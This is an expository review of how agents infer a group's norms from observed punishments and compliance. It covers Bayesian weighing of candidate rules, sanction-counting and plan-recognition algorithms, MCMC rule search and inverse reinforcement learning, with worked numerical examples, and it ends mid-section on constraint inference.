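# How agents infer norms from observed punishments, and how the inference goes wrong

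## Norms, punishments and the observer's problem

People learn many of a group's rules without anyone stating them. They watch how members behave, especially whom members punish and for what, and infer the rules from the punishments. Some artificial agents learn the same way. Suppose a new employee is sitting in on a meeting when a junior engineer's phone rings. The engineer answers it at the table while the manager is speaking, and a colleague says sharply, "Not in here." The new employee can tell that the colleague objected to something, but not to what. It could have been taking the call, talking over the manager, having a phone out at all, or doing any of these things as a junior. The colleague may also simply dislike the engineer.

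The new employee is a newcomer, an agent, human or artificial, that enters a group without knowing its norms. Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014) describe the software version in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*. In what they call an open community, nobody gives a visiting agent the norms in advance, so the agent needs an algorithm to detect them.

A norm is a rule shared in a group that marks some behaviour as permitted or forbidden, and that members uphold by reacting to what others do. Psychologists call this an injunctive norm, because it concerns what people ought to do, and distinguish it from a descriptive norm, which concerns only what people commonly do. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate the difference with a formal meeting. Most of those present sit silent and attentive, which is the descriptive norm. Some keep quiet because they expect frowns if they don't,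 which reflects the injunctive norm. A newcomer can learn the descriptive norm by watching what most people do, but needs to see reactions to learn what the group condemns. The two kinds of norm can differ. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found that people punished partners who failed to cooperate, but not partners who merely departed from what most others did.

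A sanction is a reaction that expresses approval or disapproval of an act. Praise is a sanction, but most work on inferring norms concerns punishments, and "sanction" on its own usually means a punishment. Punishment can be as light as a frown. Researchers call it third-party punishment when the act did not harm the punisher. Some theorists think a group has no norms without third-party punishment, because a victim who punishes may only be retaliating. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports this view, as well as considerable disagreement about how common third-party punishment is outside economic games and Western societies. A sanctioning opportunity is any occasion when someone could have punished an act, whether or not they did. Everyone at the table had such an opportunity during the phone call, and one person took it.

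### Why bystanders learn from a sanction

The new employee also learned something when the colleague spoke to the engineer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, build their account of norms around this effect on onlookers. In their theory, people mostly act by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text, rather than by calculating the rewards of each option. They ask, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this one, drawing partly on memories of past sanctions.

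The theory includes a formal definition of what it takes to learn from a sanction in this way. Let *o* be the situation an actor observes, *a* an act, and *m* the actor's memory. Let *m′* be the same memory with one change: after an episode in which somebody did something like *a*, somebody else now disapproves. The actor is sensitive to that sanction if

p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m),

that is, if remembering the disapproval makes the actor less likely to do *a*. Nothing in the definition requires the actor to have been the target, or even to have been present. Gossip is enough. A later statement of the theory, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, gives the example of remarking to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark and suffers nothing from it, but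 the friend's idea of how a prime minister should behave has shifted.

Leibo and colleagues therefore conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's existing norms by observing its sanctions. This assumes that newcomers can tell which actions are sanctions, and sometimes they can't. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people in the far north of Canada and did not recognise their repeated warnings against public displays of emotion. Her hosts had to apply stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood. Leibo and colleagues think such confusion is rare among people who share a culture, which seems right, but newcomers often do not share the group's culture.

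### The record and its gaps

What an observer has to work with is a list of sanctioning opportunities. Each entry gives the context, the act, the actor, the punisher if there was one, and whether anyone punished the act. A few weeks of meetings might produce these entries:

| Context | Act | Actor | Punisher | Punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, manager speaking | Takes a phone call | Junior engineer | Colleague | Yes |
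| Meeting, manager speaking | Reads messages on a phone | Designer | None | No |
| Meeting, colleague speaking | Takes a phone call | Manager | None | No |

Simulations can make such records unusually complete. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their agents access to every sanctioning event in the group, and each agent used a classifier to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved. They point out that sanctions may be the only public signal available where agents cannot, or should not, share their rewards or strategies. Even with a complete record of who punished whom, an observer must still infer the rule, and most observers have a much less complete record. They do not know which feature of the act mattered, how far the rule extends, why the punisher acted, or which cases they never saw.

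Any act has many features, and a punishment alone does not show which of them broke a norm. Among the Turkana, a nomadic pastoral people in northwest Kenya, men raid other groups for cattle, and norms support taking part. In a 2014 study described by Leibo and colleagues, Mathew and Boyd told participants stories about a warrior who had contributed too little to the fighting, either because he was a coward or because he lacked skill. Participants more often endorsed sanctions against the coward, such as criticising him, refusing to lend him an animal or refusing to let a daughter marry him. So the offence was fleeing, and a poor contribution on its own was not an offence. Mathew and Boyd could separate the two because they varied the reason for the poor contribution and kept the contribution itself the same. Someone who had watched the Turkana punish one man after one raid could not have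 done so, because the man would have both fled and contributed little.

How widely a rule applies is just as uncertain. "A theory of appropriateness" describes one author's childhood family, which expected everyone to wash their hands on coming home, a rule that didn't apply next door. The rule against littering in parks applies to everyone. A child who had seen one scolding of each kind would have no direct way to tell which rule was local and which was general. Rules also vary with role. The manager's unpunished call, in the table, could mean that managers are exempt, or that the rule covers them and nobody dared to say so.

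That last possibility involves the punisher's reasons, which can include a grudge or a wish to seem loyal to the group. Leibo and colleagues hold that onlookers learn the same lesson from a sanction whatever the punisher's motive. This is doubtful as a general claim, because an onlooker who knows the punisher is feuding with the person punished has good reason to discount the rebuke.

Some cases also never reach the observer. A newcomer has missed everything that happened before arriving and misses most of what happens in other rooms. Second-hand reports are unlikely to be a fair sample, because people talk about scoldings but not about acts that nobody minded. An observer who records only punishments would keep the first row of the table and lose the other two.

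### Weighing candidate rules with Bayes's rule

An observer who wants to handle these unknowns systematically can start by listing candidate rules, meaning the possible norms that might explain what it has seen, and then ask how well each one fits. Bayes's rule is the standard way of doing this. In words: the probability of a candidate rule after seeing the evidence is proportional to how probable the rule was beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the rule held. With *r* for a candidate rule and *D* for the data,

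P(r | D) = P(D | r) × P(r) / Σ P(D | r′) × P(r′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates r′, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. P(r) is the prior, P(D | r) the likelihood, and P(r | D) the posterior.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first two rows of the table. Suppose the new employee considers three candidates: a broad rule against using phones in meetings (prior 0.2), a narrow rule against taking calls in meetings (0.3), and no rule at all (0.5). Members punish 60 per cent of the violations they see, and they also rebuke 5 per cent of harmless acts, out of irritation or by mistake. After the rebuke for the phone call, the posteriors are 37 per cent for the broad rule, 55 per cent for the narrow one and 8 per cent for no rule. The employee now has good reason to think there is a rule, but the odds of the broad rule against the narrow one remain two to three, because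 both forbid the call.

Now the designer reads messages and nobody objects. The probability of that silence was 0.4 under the broad rule and 0.95 under each of the other candidates. The probability of the broad rule therefore falls to 20 per cent, and that of the narrow rule rises to 70 per cent. The unpunished act helps distinguish the two rules, which the punishment could not do, so it matters to record opportunities for sanctioning as well as sanctions.

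The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of enforcement. If members punish only 10 per cent of violations, the same two observations give the narrow rule a probability of 41 per cent and no rule a probability of 34 per cent, so the new employee has learned little. Assumptions about punishers and missing cases enter the calculation through the likelihood, and if they are wrong, the posterior can assign a high probability to the wrong hypothesis.

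### Why a rule's usefulness does not reveal it

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed theoretically that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other effects. This counts against narrowing the candidate rules by asking which would benefit the group, such as presuming that a rule is about disruption because phone calls disrupt meetings.

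The result grew out of the puzzle of why anyone punishes, since punishing uses up time, effort and goodwill while everyone benefits from an orderly group. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who do it. Boyd and Richerson removed this advantage in their model by having punishers also punish anyone who failed to punish. The group therefore has what is now called a metanorm, a norm about whether and how to punish violations of other norms.

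A simplified version of the argument uses two comparisons. Let *c* be what a member loses by following a rule, minus any personal benefit from following it, and let *L* be the loss that the others inflict on a member who breaks it. A member does better by obeying whenever c < L. Let *k* be what a member loses by punishing a violator, and *M* the loss that the others inflict on a member who lets a violation pass. A member does better by punishing whenever k < M. Neither comparison includes the rule's benefit to the group. Once nearly everyone both obeys and punishes, a rule that harms the group is therefore as secure as one that helps it, and which one a group ends up with depends on its history.

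*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* objects that it is questionable to assume real people punish cooperators who do not punish. The objection has some force against the model as an explanation of how cooperation arose. It does less to show that an observer can treat usefulness as a clue to which norms exist, because pointless and harmful norms are easy to find. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment and reputation can sustain, and *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that letting people punish their peers can strengthen bad norms too. In a different model, from *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, harmful norms are even as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because what matters is that a norm disadvantages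 the individual.

However, *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* treats competition between groups as the process that favours beneficial norms over others. If so, an observer may reasonably give useful rules a somewhat higher prior, but still cannot deduce the rule from its usefulness.

In the literature, a "silly rule" is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a required colour of clothing at funerals. Researchers have deliberately put such rules into simulated societies. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a rule is silly. Leibo and colleagues note that some religious rules about diet and hygiene may have protected communities from disease long before anyone understood why.

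### Is the regularity a norm at all?

A regularity in behaviour, such as colleagues leaving calls unanswered, may not reflect a rule, although the new employee has so far assumed that it does. If the meeting room has no signal, nobody takes calls there and no norm is involved. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that apply to people, animals and software, because they look only at behaviour and assume nothing about mental states.

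- **Regularity.** Does the population's behaviour become less varied over time? If it does not, there is nothing to explain.
- **Social maintenance.** Take away the members' means of rewarding and punishing one another. If the regularity disappears, their reactions were holding it up. If it survives, it may still count, provided that the same community maintained it earlier and its members have since internalised it.
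- **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times from similar starting conditions. If different runs settle on different behaviour, the regularity is a norm.

Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the only water source pass the test of regularity but not that of social maintenance, since the landscape alone explains what they do. In high-frequency trading, the pressure to be fast is social because each firm's speed hurts its rivals, but the trading fails the test of multiple equilibria because every such market moves towards the same physical limit. On the route between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Sharecropping in India shows the variation expected from multiple equilibria. In survey data from more than 300 villages, almost everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms,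 while the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

Population size can also determine whether a shared behavior counts as a norm. Anagnou and Salge apply their tests to an experiment in which 24 language model agents met in random pairs, picked a name from a list of ten, and scored points when their names matched. Each population came to share a name, and the name varied from run to run, so it qualified as a norm. In a follow-up with two words to choose from, populations above a certain size that reached agreement always settled on the same word, so that word no longer passed the third test. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

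Because this definition requires multiple equilibria, if every community came to forbid the same act, the prohibition would not count as a norm, however harshly members enforced it. A newcomer would still benefit from learning it. Newcomers also cannot run the tests, since they can neither turn off a group's sanctions nor replay its history. Usually the closest they can come is to compare the group with similar ones, as in the survey of Indian villages.

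## Inferring rules from a record of who was punished

The simplest way to use a record of punishments is to count what people do shortly before someone punishes them. In *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010) built software agents that do this with an algorithm called Candidate Norm Inference. They tested it in a simulated park where agents walk around, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents yell at those who litter, and a newcomer who sees the yelling has to work out what caused it.

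### Counting what comes before a sanction

The whole procedure, from the sanction to the final check, has five steps.

1. The agent records the events it can see, up to a limit such as the last 20, and picks out the sanctions. Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that it can already recognise a yell or a disapproving shake of the head.
2. For each sanction, the agent looks back over a short window and lists the last few things the offender did. With a window of three events, one list might be: eat, litter, move.
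3. The agent deletes very common events from the lists. If more than half of all recorded events are moves, for example, it assumes that nobody is punishing movement.
4. The agent counts how many lists contain each event, then each sequence of two events, and so on up to the length of the window. Any pattern whose share of the lists reaches a chosen threshold becomes a candidate norm.
5. The agent asks a neighbour whether its leading candidate is a norm. If the neighbour says no, the agent asks about the next one.

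The agent counts sequences as well as single events because a group might tolerate littering once but not twice. In Savarimuthu and colleagues' worked example, the agent has ten lists. The offender ate and then littered in all ten, and littered and then ate in five. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the agent identifies four candidate norms: against eating, littering, eating and then littering, and littering and then eating. Raising the threshold to 100 per cent removes only the last of these. The agent cannot tell from the counts whether people object to eating, to littering, or to eating and then littering.

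In the simulation, a high threshold was misleading. Four of the park's 100 agents punished littering. One agent had recorded eating before every sanction, but littering before only half. At a threshold of 25 per cent it had seven candidate norms, and at 50 per cent it had three, including one against littering. At 100 per cent it had only a norm against eating. The strictest threshold had removed the real norm and kept a spurious one, meaning a norm that an observer infers although the group does not hold it.

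The algorithm makes this mistake because it estimates how often people who were punished had eaten, when the newcomer needs to know how often people who eat are punished. An act can come before every punishment just because everyone does it all the time. Deleting common events is a crude protection against this, since it would also delete common violations such as speeding.

Much therefore depends on the final check, which must also deal with what Savarimuthu and colleagues call a rogue agent, one that punishes actions at random. They suggest that a newcomer could ask such a punisher for its reason, but they did not test this. A contributor to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) calls it naive to assume that a sanction signals a shared expectation, because studies have traced many sanctions to errors, delayed reactions, revenge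 or retaliation. Asking around helps only if the neighbours are honest and have not made the same wrong inference.

Punishment may also come too late for an agent to connect it to the offence. A speeding fine may arrive days later, when the offence is no longer in the window of events the agent considers. A longer window would include the offence, but also many irrelevant events.

Later work kept the basic design. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013) uses the same kind of pattern mining in the same park, under the name Prohibition Norm Identification. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a similar method, the Potential Norms Mining Algorithm, which formats and filters observed events before extracting candidate norms. Its designers tested it in a simulated elevator.

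### Noticing what someone failed to do

Sometimes the offence is an omission, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping. A missing tip is not an event, so counting the events before the sanction cannot detect it. Obligation Norm Inference, the version of the algorithm for obligations, instead compares the customers whom waiters punished with those whom nobody punished.

The agent looks for sequences that the punished customers have in common, such as paying and then leaving. It then searches the visits of unpunished customers for longer sequences that contain the same events in the same order. If the unpunished customers all paid, tipped and left, the tip is the step the punished customers skipped. The agent asks a neighbour whether customers must tip after paying.

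In a simulated restaurant with 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not and four waiters, the agent identified the tipping norm more reliably when it looked further back. With a window of one event, tipping was its only candidate norm in 5 per cent of 20 attempts and one of several in another 65 per cent. With a window of five events, which covered a whole visit from arrival to departure, tipping was the only candidate in 85 per cent of attempts. The longer window gave the agent more context to compare, so fewer accidental patterns remained as candidates.

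In the park version, the agent doesn't compare people who were punished with people who weren't. If it also looked at people who ate and went unpunished, it could learn that eating was harmless.

### Learning from people who comply

Both versions need a steady supply of violations. Where people nearly always obey, there is little to punish, and a newcomer may wait a long time before it sees anyone punished. Agents may also lose norms they have learned, because in these simulations they recheck their norms at intervals and drop any for which they no longer see sanctions. In one run of the restaurant simulation, waiters stopped punishing at step 300, and by step 500 every agent had dropped the tipping norm. Dropping it is reasonable if the waiters no longer care about tips, but agents would also drop it if the punishments had stopped because every customer had started to tip.

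*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) raised this objection and proposed learning from the people who comply. The observer can then infer norms without seeing any sanctions, but must know the plans available to everyone, such as the possible routes between two cities.

The observer watches someone act and infers the person's goal. It then generates all the other plans that would have reached that goal from the same starting point, and compares them with what the person did. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, a rule against passing through London would explain why.

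The basic method assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm. The observer therefore removes anything a traveller does from the list of possible prohibitions, and adds to it anything that appears only in the unused plans. The list of possible obligations starts with everything, and the observer removes whatever someone pursuing the same goal left out. After many journeys, the steps that every traveller takes remain as possible obligations, and the steps that every traveller avoids remain as possible prohibitions.

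If even one person skips an obligatory step, this method permanently rules out the obligation. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore offer a second version that counts, for each possible norm, the occasions that fit it and those that do not. The observer accepts the norm if the ratio between the two counts is above a threshold.

However, avoidance can have many causes besides norms. Drivers may avoid a road because it is full of potholes. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost between actions produce false positives in their method. The observer also infers many false obligations when it sees only a few journeys, because a handful of travellers will do many of the same things by chance. Oren and Meneguzzi saw this in an unpublished test on a simulated road network, although the method did identify the prohibited and obligatory places and actions when all the drivers complied.

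Real prohibitions can lead an observer to infer false ones. Suppose norms forbid two squares on a grid, and a third square can be reached only through one of them. Nobody who obeys the norms will ever enter the third square, so the observer concludes that it is also forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi regard this error as harmless in practice, since a compliant agent could not reach the square anyway. The error would matter if the group dropped the real norms, because the observer might keep avoiding a square that was never forbidden.

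Some of the obligations the method finds may also be merely descriptive norms. Oren and Meneguzzi note that people may follow an informal convention because they have no alternative or because it suits them.

### Combining punished and unpunished acts

Bayes's rule can combine both kinds of evidence. In the park example, suppose a newcomer considers three possibilities: a rule against littering (prior 0.1), a rule against eating (0.1) and no rule (0.8). People punish a violation with probability 0.3 and any other act with probability 0.01. The newcomer then sees someone eat, litter and get punished.

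Multiplying each prior by the probability of that punishment gives 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for each of the two rules, and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for no rule. Dividing each number by their sum, 0.068, gives the probabilities in the third column of the table below. The newcomer is now fairly sure that there is a rule, but considers the two rules equally likely.

Seven more people then eat, put their litter in a bin and go unpunished. If there were a rule against eating, all seven would escape punishment with probability 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. Under either of the other candidates, the probability would be 0.99⁷, or about 0.93.

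| Candidate | Prior | After one person eats, litters and is punished | After seven people eat without littering and go unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No littering | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| No eating | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| No rule | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

An observer who saw only the punished cases could not tell which of the two rules was in force. If a second person ate, littered and was punished, the probability that there is no rule would fall below 0.01, but the two rules would still be equally likely, at almost 0.50 each, and would remain so after a hundred such cases.

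The seven people who ate without littering make "no eating" less probable, so "no littering" and "no rule" both become more probable than they were after the punishment. The odds of "no littering" against "no rule" stay at 3.75 to 1, because someone who does not litter cannot test a rule against littering. To learn whether the original yell was enforcement or bad temper, the newcomer has to see what happens to other people who litter.

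*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, drawing on work by two of its co-authors, Savarimuthu and Oren. *NormGym* (2026), a test of newcomers in simulated communities, relies on the same two sources of evidence: compliance, which narrows the candidate norms, and sanctions, which show directly what the community forbids.

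In their model, agents travel through a network of points, and norms restrict their routes. A norm can require or forbid a visit to a particular point. It may apply only after the agent has reached another point, in which case it covers either the next step or the rest of the journey. The observer scores every norm of these kinds.

These candidates do not exclude one another, since several norms can hold at once. The observer therefore does not divide a total probability of one among them, as in the park example. Instead it compares each candidate *r* separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms:

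odds of r after data D = odds of r before × P(D | r) / P(D | no norm).

One part of the likelihood comes from sanctions. Cranefield and colleagues assumed that agents notice 99 per cent of violations, punish 99 per cent of those they notice, and punish for some unrelated reason after 1 per cent of all steps. A violation therefore leads to a punishment about 98 per cent of the time. Each punished violation of a candidate rule raises the odds of the rule by a factor of about 98, and each unpunished one lowers them by a factor of about 50. If enforcement were as patchy as in the park example, the odds would rise by a factor of 30 and fall by a factor of only 1.4, so an unpunished violation would be much weaker evidence against the rule.

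The other part comes from the choice of route, and here Cranefield and colleagues adapted Oren and Meneguzzi's idea. They assumed that a traveller usually picks at random among the routes that comply with the norm, and occasionally picks among all routes. Suppose four routes lead to the destination and two of them pass through a certain station. Without a norm, each route has a probability of 0.25. If a norm forbids the station and travellers choose only among compliant routes 99 per cent of the time, each route that avoids the station has a probability of just under 0.5. Each traveller who avoids the station almost doubles the odds that the norm exists, so after five such travellers the odds are about 31 times higher, even if no one has been sanctioned. One traveller who passes through the station divides the odds by 100.

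These numbers apply when travellers have no other reason to prefer a route, as in the experiments, which gave all routes equal weight. The method can also account for cheaper or more popular routes if the observer knows about them. Otherwise the observer will mistake a station that travellers avoid because it is slow for a forbidden one.

### How the methods compare

Cranefield and colleagues tested the three approaches on a network of 35 points, with seven norms in force out of 1,932 possible ones. They judged each learner by the routes it would take after adopting the norms it had inferred. Precision was the percentage of those routes that complied with the real norms. Recall was the percentage of all truly compliant routes that the learner still allowed itself. The table gives the average precision and recall after 20 observations, for different probabilities that a traveller would ignore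 the norms.

| Method | 1% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 65 / 96 | 67 / 85 | 62 / 81 | 57 / 74 |
| Counting events around sanctions | 45 / 5 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Plan recognition | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The older methods failed because they inferred so many nonexistent restrictions that they ruled out every permitted route. The counting method did worse as violations became more common, even though it learns from violations. It inferred about eight norms when violations were rare and about 17 when they were frequent. Plan recognition inferred more than 25 at every violation rate.

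The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method. Cranefield and colleagues wrote the norms in the language their own method uses, and they acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged the others. They also gave the Bayesian learner a lot of information in advance, including every traveller's goal and possible routes. Even so, about a third of the routes it chose broke a real norm. It also adopted the 18 highest-ranked candidates, although only seven norms were in force. Cranefield and colleagues chose this policy, reasoning that a cautious newcomer may prefer to obey a few imaginary rules rather than miss a real one.

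Seeing sanctions helped most when people broke the norms often. With violations at 30 per cent, a learner that saw sanctions had higher precision but lower recall than one that did not. The learner that saw sanctions broke fewer norms but also avoided more permitted routes, possibly because some of the punishments it saw were unrelated to norms.

### Searching rules that no one can list in advance

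Scoring every candidate is possible with 1,932 norms, but many ordinary rules have conditions and exceptions that can grow without limit. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the fixed list with a grammar that generates rules much as a language's grammar generates sentences. Each choice in the grammar has a probability, and together these probabilities determine the priors. In their experiment, "no norm" had a prior of 0.5, and simple, general rules had higher priors than long or specific ones.

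They searched this space with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore possibilities by moving among them at random. The program starts with a rule from the grammar and creates a new one by replacing a randomly chosen part. It then compares the two rules on their priors and how well they explain the observations. It moves to the new rule if the comparison is favourable, and sometimes even if it is not, to avoid getting stuck. Over a long enough run, the time it spends on each rule should be proportional to that rule's posterior probability.

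Cranefield and Dhiman tested the method on a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks between three zones. The observer sees where the robot puts each block, and no sanctions occur. If a rule allows only one zone for a block, a compliant robot always puts it there, whereas without a norm the probability is one in three. After five such moves by a compliant robot, the observations are 3⁵, or 243, times more probable under the rule than under no norm. The calculation also allows for the robot ignoring the norms on a fixed share of occasions, and the observer knows this share in advance.

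The search had to discover a fairly complicated rule. After placing a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, except that it could put square blocks in zone 3. When the robot ignored norms at most 25 per cent of the time, the search found this rule, or an equivalent one, and gave it the highest posterior probability. When the robot ignored norms more often, "no norm" sometimes scored better than the true rule. This is reasonable, because people's behaviour gives little evidence of a rule they often ignore.

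Even when the program picked the wrong rule, it usually behaved well. When it followed the rule it had visited most often, its precision ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 and its recall from 0.88 to 0.98, measured by behaviour as before. Several rules can permit nearly the same moves in a given task. If the only green block on the table is square, for example, a ban on placing green squares in zone 1 has the same effect as a ban on placing anything green there. A newcomer that adopts one of these rules will fit in until the task changes and the rules permit different moves.

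There are reasons for caution about these results. Cranefield and Dhiman tried only one true rule in the robot task, with three trials at each rate of disobedience. A standard check also showed that separate runs of the search had not settled on the same distribution, so the program's posterior probabilities are unreliable. The search was still good at finding a high-scoring rule. On the earlier network task, the method did about as well as its Bayesian predecessor when violations were rare, but about 7 per cent worse on precision and 5 per cent worse on recall when the violation rate was 30 per cent.

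### Learning several norms at once without sanctions

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) studied learning from behaviour in a more complex simulated world, which they also used to study how norms arise and pass between generations. Agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Some agents are cleaners and some are farmers, and each has its own territory. The norms prohibit some actions, such as entering someone else's territory where there are apples, and require others. Cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted, and farmers must pay the cleaners in apples.

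No agent in this world punishes another. The learner assumes that the others share a set of norms, know them with certainty and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. It can then treat an apparent sacrifice as evidence of a norm. For example, an agent that wants apples but walks past ripe ones may be following a norm that protects them.

For each candidate rule *r*, the learner updates its belief after every step:

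new P(r) ∝ π(a | h, s, r) × old P(r).

Here π is the probability that the other agents would take the actions *a* that the learner has just seen, in the current situation *s* and after the history *h*, if *r* were the only norm. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate π, the learner works out the value Q of each possible action to an agent that wants apples and wants to comply with *r*. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), so better actions are more likely, but agents can still make poor choices. An action that breaks *r* has a low value under *r*, so seeing it lowers the learner's belief in *r*.

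In the main experiment, the learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It chose among 68 candidate rules and adopted those whose probability reached 0.95. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error, without a model of their world. Much of the learner's advantage comes from starting with a reasonably accurate model of its surroundings and a list of candidates that included all five norms. It also needed more computation per step.

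The learner had the most trouble with the farmer's obligation to pay. After 300 steps, its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the obligation did not exist. People do not usually make this mistake about norms that are hard to satisfy, and they consider a debt binding even when the debtor is struggling to pay it.

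The learner's more common mistake was adopting norms that weren't real. Recall here is the share of real norms that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of adopted norms that were real. With five norms in force, recall rose from 0.25 after a quarter of the episode to 0.83 at the end, while precision fell from 0.47 to 0.32. These averages imply that the learner finished with roughly 13 norms, about four of them real and nine spurious. With only one norm in force, final precision was 0.06, which again implies about nine spurious norms, so the learner was inferring the spurious norms from something other than the real ones.

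Some mistaken rules came from situations that the agents avoided by accident. The cleaner kept the river's pollution from ever rising above 55 per cent, and the learner concluded that agents must not move when pollution was above that level. In a model where agents plan ahead, avoiding a situation can look like obeying a rule about it. The error resembles the one about the unreachable square in Oren and Meneguzzi's grid. Longer observation does not correct it, because the cleaner keeps pollution too low for the learner to see whether agents would move. Sanctions would not correct it either, since nobody gets a chance to break the imaginary rule. If the cleaner left and pollution rose above 55 per cent, the learner might stand still for no reason.

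Other spurious norms came from rules that overlap. An agent that cleans a river when pollution is above 40 per cent is complying with a rule to clean above 40 per cent, but also with a rule to clean above 30 per cent. Someone who already knew of the 30 per cent rule would not need the other rule to explain the cleaning. Statisticians use the term "explaining away" for this effect, in which evidence accounted for by one cause gives less support to other causes. The learner could not do this, because it updated its belief in each rule as though no other norm existed.

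An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two overlapping rules each have a prior probability of 0.1, and an act has a probability of 0.6 if at least one of the rules holds and 0.1 if neither does. The learner sees the act three times. Updating the rules separately gives each a probability of 0.96, so a learner with a threshold of 0.95 adopts both. Updating them together gives each a probability of about 0.52, and the probability that both hold is only 0.05. The evidence strongly supports the conclusion that at least one rule holds, and separate updating counts that support twice. Cranefield and colleagues' network method has the same weakness because it also compares each norm separately with the hypothesis that there is no norm.

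Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accepted this weakness to keep the calculation manageable. An exact update would have to consider every possible set of rules, and 68 candidate rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets. For future work, they suggest that the learner could still assess the rules one at a time, then combine the results to judge which sets best explain what it has seen.

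## Inferring norms from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner started with the information that the other agents wanted apples. An observer often also has to work out what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning methods use people's behaviour to infer what they want, and some also infer rules.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error a policy that collects as much reward as it can. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation, and a reward function gives a number for each action in each situation. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of situations and actions, such as one walk across a park. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from trajectories and searches for a reward function that would explain them.

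### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose people in a park walk around a lawn, although crossing it would be quicker. They may be obeying a rule against walking on the grass. Or there may be no rule, and they may dislike wet grass as much as ten extra minutes of walking. As long as crossing saves less than ten minutes, both explanations predict the same walks. If a new fence made the way round 20 minutes longer than crossing, people who dislike wet grass would cross, but people who obey the rule would still walk around.

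Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme case of this ambiguity. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints (absolute bans on situations or actions) can explain the same demonstrations (the trajectories that the learner observes).

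Many methods build on the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Entropy is a measure of randomness. The model assumes that behaviour is as random as possible while still matching certain averages in the demonstrations, such as the average time people spend on grass. The probability of a trajectory ξ is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward R(ξ):

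P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. β describes how consistently people pursue the reward. When β is zero, they act at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best option. Suppose crossing the lawn takes four minutes, going round takes five, and the reward is minus the number of minutes. People then cross 73 per cent of the time if β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time if β = 3.

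The model selects a single distribution over trajectories, but the observer cannot tell from it whether walking on grass has a low reward because a rule forbids it or because it gets shoes wet.

### Finding what people avoid although it would pay

Constraint inference reduces the ambiguity by assuming that the observer already knows the reward. The observer then looks for things that people avoid even though doing them would pay. In Scobee and Sastry's version, the likelihood of *N* demonstrations *D* under a set of constraints *C* is

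P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)ᴺ,

where the product runs over the demonstrations, and β is now part of R. If any demonstration breaks a constraint, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise the top of the fraction is the same for every *C*, so only Z(C) matters. A constraint removes trajectories from that sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. If the removed trajectories held a share *m* of the probability, the likelihood rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m)ᴺ.

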